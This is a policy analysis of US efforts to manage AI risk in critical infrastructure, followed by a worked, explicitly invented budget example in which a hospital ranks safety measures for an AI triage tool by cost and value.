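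The main American efforts are voluntary. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced work on a profile that would apply its AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. According to Sheh and Stanley's (2026) concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the profile should help operators choose safeguards and specify what they need from developers and suppliers, such as predictable behaviour and a safe way to fail. The note contains aims and requests for examples, but no requirements that a hospital could put in a contract.

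Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards require. The commitments could slow hurried releases, but they don't cover the hospitals and utilities that use the models.

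Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI adoption in American critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to protect against its risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The designation would bring federal help with security, but agencies would first have to decide which of them should lead.

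### A hospital with $60,000 to spend

Suppose a regional hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day and uses the same AI triage tool as 39 other hospitals. The hospital has $60,000 for safety measures in the first year, and staff time costs $60 an hour. All these figures are invented.

| Order | Measure | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the nurse in charge switch the tool off, and write a short manual procedure | $4,000 |
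| 2 | Give 60 nurses four hours of manual triage practice each | $14,400 |
| 3 | Block low risk scores until someone has measured the patient's blood pressure | $10,000 |
| 4 | Check 300 cases before each of six updates | $9,000 |
| 5 | Have a person confirm triage scores before they change the bed plan | $11,000 |
| 6 | Map the suppliers behind each AI system | $6,000 |

These measures cost $54,400 in total. The first two take priority because they help whether the tool is wrong, offline or withdrawn. They also make the other measures more useful. For example, if a check finds a fault after the vendor has replaced the old version, the hospital's only immediate option is to switch the tool off, which is safe only if the nurses can rank patients by hand.

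The drills are also much better value than a second supplier. Suppose the tool is down for 40 hours a year, during which about 333 patients arrive. Nurses who are out of practice misrank 10% of them, and practised nurses misrank 5%. The drills therefore prevent about 17 misrankings a year, at roughly $860 each.

A second supplier would cost $200,000 and cover 30 of those 40 hours, or about 250 patients. If the AI misranks 3% of patients, the second supplier would prevent about 17 misrankings when the nurses are out of practice, at more than $11,000 each, but only 5 once they have practised, at $40,000 each.

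The blood pressure rule comes third because it removes a known danger at all hours, though it will slow the queue on busy nights. The check on updates may be even better value than the drills. A faulty update that goes unnoticed for 30 days misranks 120 patients, so if the check stops one such update every five years, it prevents an average of 24 misrankings a year at $375 each. The confirmation step takes ten minutes per shift and stops a bad score from automatically reducing the number of intensive care beds. The map comes last because it prevents nothing until the hospital acts on it, but the hospital needs it before paying for any backup supplier.

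An outside audit at $60,000 would use up the whole budget. But the 40 hospitals use the same tool, so they could share one audit for $1,500 each, which this hospital can still afford, though each would have to set its own alert threshold. The order would also change if nobody could do the AI's job by hand in time. Drills would then be of little use, and the hospital would need a tested automatic fallback before it started using the tool.
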